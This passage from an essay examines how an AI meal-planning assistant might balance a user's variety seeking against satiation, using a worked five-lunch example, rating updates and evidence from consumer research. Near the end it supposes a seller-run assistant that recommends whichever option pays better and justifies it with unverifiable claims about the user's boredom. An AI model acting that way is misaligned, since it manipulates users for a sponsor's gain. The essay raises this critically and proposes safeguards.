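Matz and colleagues also had GPT-4o choose between pairs of Facebook pages that 1,000 users already followed. The personalised agents' choices covered a narrower range of categories than random picks, by 0.31 standard deviations. But any consistent taste would narrow the range, and the users never chose between the same pairs, so we can't tell whether they would have picked more variety themselves.

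None of these agents could pick the same item twice, so the experiments can't show whether a language model would plan curry for both Monday and Thursday. Nobody appears to have published a test that allows repeats, let alone one that follows people through the week to see whether they enjoyed the plan.

Some meal planners may favour variety by design. *Can Personal Requirements Become Supervision for Planning?* (2026) presents a diet planner called Noura, whose evaluator measures how often foods repeat and how much the days overlap. Noura revises the meals until the plan meets the person's requirements or it reaches its revision limit, and the records then serve as training data. If the requirement is five different lunches, the planner could learn to produce them whether or not the person eats them. *LAPPI* (2025) describes another planner, whose prompt tells the model to justify its five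 recipes by "focusing on balance, variety, or key factors". This instruction may well lead the model to choose more varied recipes, though that is a guess.

#### Simulated users

Testing planning rules on simulated users would be faster than testing them on real people. In *LLM-Based Multi-Agent System for Simulating and Analyzing Marketing and Consumer Behavior* (2025), simulated diners formed habits and also sought variety, without fixed rules for either. However, switching between restaurants is easy to produce and is weak evidence of satiation.

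*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) found that language models making repeated choices showed some of the same overall tendencies as people but responded very differently to recent events. Satiation is a response to recent events, so simulated users may be least reliable at reproducing satiation, which an assistant needs to predict when it plans consumption.

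A simulator's settings can also interfere with one another. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) reports that a setting for how active a simulated user is also affects what the user prefers, although designers usually assume it affects only how long the user browses. A designer who made a simulated user more easily bored might similarly change its favourite foods accidentally.

### Six rules and the evidence for them

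Without a direct test, we have to draw the rules for a planning assistant from separate findings on satiation, choice and learning. In this table, "tested" means a study measured the effect, though usually not in an assistant, and "inferred" means the rule follows from a model or from evidence about something else.

| Rule | Closest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate recovery time by category | People tired of chocolate but not of french fries | Difference between foods tested; use in planning inferred |
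| Ask about each occasion separately, with its date visible | Students planned less variety for weeks after first planning for days | Comparing intervals tested; showing a date inferred |
| Fix quantities early but leave the order open | The pack formula, and yogurt purchases that fit it | Advantage proved in a model; use in planning inferred |
| Make swaps easy | 37 of 84 students wanted to change a planned snack | Wish to swap tested; benefit inferred |
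| Record swaps, leftovers and ratings, with the time since the last serving | Daily choices alone can't separate taste from satiation | Inferred |
| Budget for novelty separately from relief of satiation | Unfamiliar content helped most when the recommender could learn from the response | Tested on a content platform; inferred for meals |

A new user has no history, so the assistant has to start from an average for the category and move towards the person's own data. If $\bar{\ell}_n$ is the average loss of enjoyment $n$ days after the last serving, and $\ell_{n,1}, \dots, \ell_{n,k}$ are the losses this person has shown at that interval, a simple estimate is

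$$\hat{\ell}_n = \frac{m\,\bar{\ell}_n + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\ell_{n,i}}{m+k}$$

The number $m$ is how many observations the average counts for. It should be large if people in the category are similar and small if they differ a lot. Categories should follow flavour and texture more than brand, since satiation spreads between products that taste and feel alike.

Showing the date may not be enough to make people think about the interval, since the snack planners seemed to neglect it unless they had planned for days first. So the assistant could state the interval, for instance by saying that Thursday is three days after the last burrito. It could also ask what the person thinks they *will* want, since people's forecasts in the snack study were less varied than their plans.

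The assistant should also ask its questions in the same form each time. *Bundle Selection and Variety Seeking* reports that layout affects choices, so an assistant that switches between item-by-item choices and ready-made plans could mistake the effect of the format for a change in taste.

Leaving the order of meals open helps only if the food keeps. If the salad will wilt by Tuesday, the person has to eat it first, whatever they feel like eating. Swaps also have to be nearly as easy as keeping to the plan. If a swap takes ten taps and adds a delivery fee, people will eat what is there, and the record will look the same as if they were satisfied with the plan.

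### Five lunches

Suppose a user asks on Sunday for five different lunches for the working week, as they did on the previous four Sundays. Each week they ate a burrito on Monday and noodles on Tuesday. But they replaced 8 of the 12 dishes planned for Wednesday to Friday, always with another burrito or more noodles. On average, they bought two lunches a week that they didn't eat.

The assistant estimates that a burrito is worth 9 points of enjoyment, noodles 8.5, and lentil soup or any of the other familiar dishes 7. A dish loses 3 points if the user had it the day before, 1.5 if they had it two days before, and half as much again for each further day. Losses from several servings add up. Ignoring anything left over from the previous week, the estimates give these totals:

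| Monday to Friday | Enjoyment |
|---|---|
| Burrito, noodles and three other dishes | 38.5 |
| Burrito, noodles, burrito, noodles, burrito | 39.1 |
| Burrito, noodles, soup, burrito, noodles | **40.5** |

The estimates can explain the swaps. On Wednesday a burrito is worth 7.5 and the soup 7, so the user goes back to burritos. If they had the soup on Wednesday instead, a burrito would be worth 8.25 on Thursday. Even so, the five different lunches come within 2 points of the best week. The user probably loses more from the two uneaten lunches than from any satiation.

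#### What the assistant orders on Sunday

Before buying anything, the assistant sends this message:

> You asked for five different lunches. In the past four weeks, you replaced 8 of the 12 lunches planned for Wednesday to Friday with a burrito or noodles. Would you like to choose all five now, or choose a burrito, noodles and lentil soup now and decide on Thursday and Friday nearer the time? You could still have five different lunches if you wait.

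If the user doesn't answer, the assistant orders all five, as requested. In this example, the user takes the second option, so the assistant buys three lunches and leaves open what order to eat them in and what to have on Thursday and Friday.

Some people will still find this paternalistic, because the user stated a clear wish and the assistant replied with a reason to doubt it. That reason is also weaker than it looks, since the evidence that people get more enjoyment from less varied plans comes from small experiments with music and photographs. An assistant that quietly replaced the five lunches with two favourites would be overriding the user based on those experiments.

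But the user also made the Wednesday choices, and the message only describes what they did. They can reject the suggestion with one tap, and if they reject it twice, the assistant should stop making it. Asking before spending is sensible anyway, because most consumers say they don't trust AI enough to let it spend their money (Sataua, 2026, *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*).

The assistant could also ask once why the user wants five different lunches. If they expect to get bored, the record of swaps suggests that they tire of burritos less than they expect. If they want a healthier diet, the record doesn't address that concern. The user should then decide whether to prioritize what they plan, enjoy or remember, and the assistant might help by varying the beans and vegetables in the burrito. If they want to discover new dishes, the three familiar alternatives to burritos were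 the wrong dishes to order.

#### What happens during the week

The user eats the burrito on Monday and the noodles on Tuesday, and rates them 9 and 8.5, as expected. On Wednesday they swap the soup for a second burrito, which arrives before lunch, and rate it 8.5. The soup is still in the fridge, so the assistant suggests it for Thursday instead of ordering something else. The user eats it and rates it 7.5.

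On Thursday evening the assistant asks about Friday's lunch, giving the date and mentioning that it will be three days since the user last had noodles. The user chooses noodles. By the end of Friday's lunch, they have bought five lunches and eaten all of them, with three different dishes instead of five.

The assistant then updates its estimates:

- Two days after the previous burrito, the user's rating was 0.5 points below 9. The category average was a loss of 1.5, and the assistant counts it as four observations. The new estimate is $(4 \times 1.5 + 0.5)/5 = 1.3$.
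- On Wednesday the user preferred a burrito they were probably still a little tired of to a soup they hadn't had for days. This suggests that the gap in base preference is larger than the loss from satiation. A static learner would conclude only that they like burritos more.
- The soup's rating of 7.5 raises its estimated base preference from 7 to 7.1, with the same weighting. Wednesday's swap is no reason to think that the user has gone off soup.
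- Thursday's choice of soup counts for very little, because the soup was already at home and paid for.

If the assistant collects ratings only on days when the user feels like a burrito, it will overestimate how quickly their enjoyment of burritos recovers, because it gets no ratings from days when another burrito would have been unwelcome. With the user's consent, it could sometimes pick at random between two lunches they find acceptable. This would reduce the bias and also vary the intervals between servings.

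#### When the plan changes the choice

A plan can influence the choices that are supposed to test it, as the written forecasts in the snack study may have done. If the calendar shows a burrito for Thursday, the user may eat one because it was planned. The assistant would then record a correct prediction and become more confident that the user wants burritos on Thursdays.

Leaving Thursday blank reduces this risk, though the Sunday message could have a similar effect by describing the user as someone who always goes back to burritos. The assistant can measure part of this influence by suggesting a dish on some randomly chosen days and asking an open question on others. If the user chooses burritos much more often when they are suggested, the assistant should give less weight to choices that follow a suggestion.

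### How much of the plan should be new?

An assistant that learns from each lunch and then suggests the next could also narrow what a person eats. Matz and colleagues found the largest drop in variety in a similar setup, where the agent chose one item at a time and added each pick to the person's history. The user in the example might never find out that they like Korean food, because the burrito looks like the safer choice every week.

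This is the reason for a separate novelty budget, such as one new dish for lunch every two weeks. The soup gave the user a break from burritos, but the assistant learned little from it because it was already familiar. If one "variety" setting controlled both breaks and novelty, the assistant might respond to boredom with unfamiliar dishes. If the user disliked those dishes, the assistant could wrongly infer that they dislike variety.

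Whether a new dish is worth trying depends on how long the user will benefit from the result. Suppose that new dishes are on average 2 points worse than the lunch they replace, but one in ten becomes a favourite that adds a point to every later week. Each trial loses an average of 2 points now and gains an average of 0.1 points a week, so it makes up the loss after 20 weeks. Trying new dishes is therefore more worthwhile for somebody who has just started a job than for somebody about to leave. One low rating may not show that the user will always dislike a dish, since people can come to like an unfamiliar food after several servings.

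#### A case for more variety early on

The same reasoning favours variety at the start of a routine, and some field evidence supports this. Memmi and Etkin (2024), in *The Role of Product Variety in New Consumption Routines*, studied people trying to form a flossing habit. Over six weeks, those who used several kinds of dental floss kept to the routine more consistently than those who used one kind, according to ARF's summary, *Variety plays an important role in forming new consumption routines*. Variety also reportedly made flossing more enjoyable and helped people develop preferences.

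Memmi and Etkin suggest that novices, in particular, use variety to explore and find out what suits them. Someone who has found a floss that doesn't hurt their gums has one less reason to give up flossing. MSI's *Can Variety Be Habit Forming?* therefore recommends variety in people's initial assortments, especially for novices and new categories.

People probably don't tire of mint floss the way they tire of curry, so the floss study is better evidence for exploration than for relief of satiation. The summaries also don't include a sample size or effect size, so we can't tell how much difference the variety made.

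Earlier research by Etkin and Rebecca Ratner is consistent with this. *If consumers are close to fitness goals* (2011), a summary of that research, reports that limited variety motivates people who feel they are making progress towards a goal, but not people who feel further away. Variety may therefore help most at the start of a routine, if people feel further from their goal at that stage, although the study concerned the products people use to reach a goal, not the stages of a habit.

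For the five-lunch user, the user's level of experience matters more than the number of different lunches. In their first week, the assistant should have bought five different lunches without comment, because neither of them knew yet which two would become favourites. It could then have reduced the variety as the ratings diverged. If the user later started a vegetarian diet, they would be a novice again, and the assistant should return to a more varied order.

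### Who profits from a varied basket?

The three-lunch order would be bad for a shop that earns more when people buy more, because the shop used to sell the user two more lunches that were thrown away. The shop would also usually sell more ingredients for five different home-cooked dishes than for two. A seller's assistant could present this extra variety as a service to the user.

Instacart says orders placed with its assistant are generally larger than typical orders (PYMNTS, June 2026). The company takes this as a sign that customers find the assistant useful and rely on it for weekly shopping. That may be right, since people planning a week of meals would have placed larger orders anyway. But orders would also be larger if customers bought food they ended up throwing away, so basket size doesn't show whether the planning was useful.

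Advertising adds another incentive. PYMNTS's *Instacart’s AI Assistant Turns Chitchat Into Cha-Ching* (2026) reported in August that Instacart wanted to sell ads in its AI assistant's conversations. By December the company was testing them in Clementine, its shopping assistant, according to PYMNTS's *Instacart Tests Ads in AI Shopping Assistant Clementine* (2026). ChatGPT also shows ads to some users. Thurrott's *ChatGPT Go is Now Available Worldwide* includes an example in which a labelled ad for hot sauce follows a set of Mexican recipes. Constantin reports that Meta, by contrast, has promised to keep conversations with Muse away from advertising.

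None of this shows that sellers use assistants to push variety. Sellers can also profit from repetition, for example through a subscription to the same coffee or a discount on a pack of twelve. The danger is that the assistant will recommend whichever of the two pays better and justify it with what it knows about the user's satiation. A claim that the user is "probably bored of burritos by now" would be hard for the user to check, and the incentive to make it would be strongest when another dish had a sponsor.

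This suggests a few precautions, though all of them are inferred. The assistant could show the user the ratings and dates behind any claim that they are tired of something. It could keep sponsored dishes out of the novelty budget, so that the user's few experiments go to the dishes they are most likely to enjoy. The company could judge the assistant by what share of the lunches people eat and how they rate them. The company could also test whether advertising affects the plans by randomly switching ads off for some users, then comparing how many different dishes each group buys and how many dishes it throws away.
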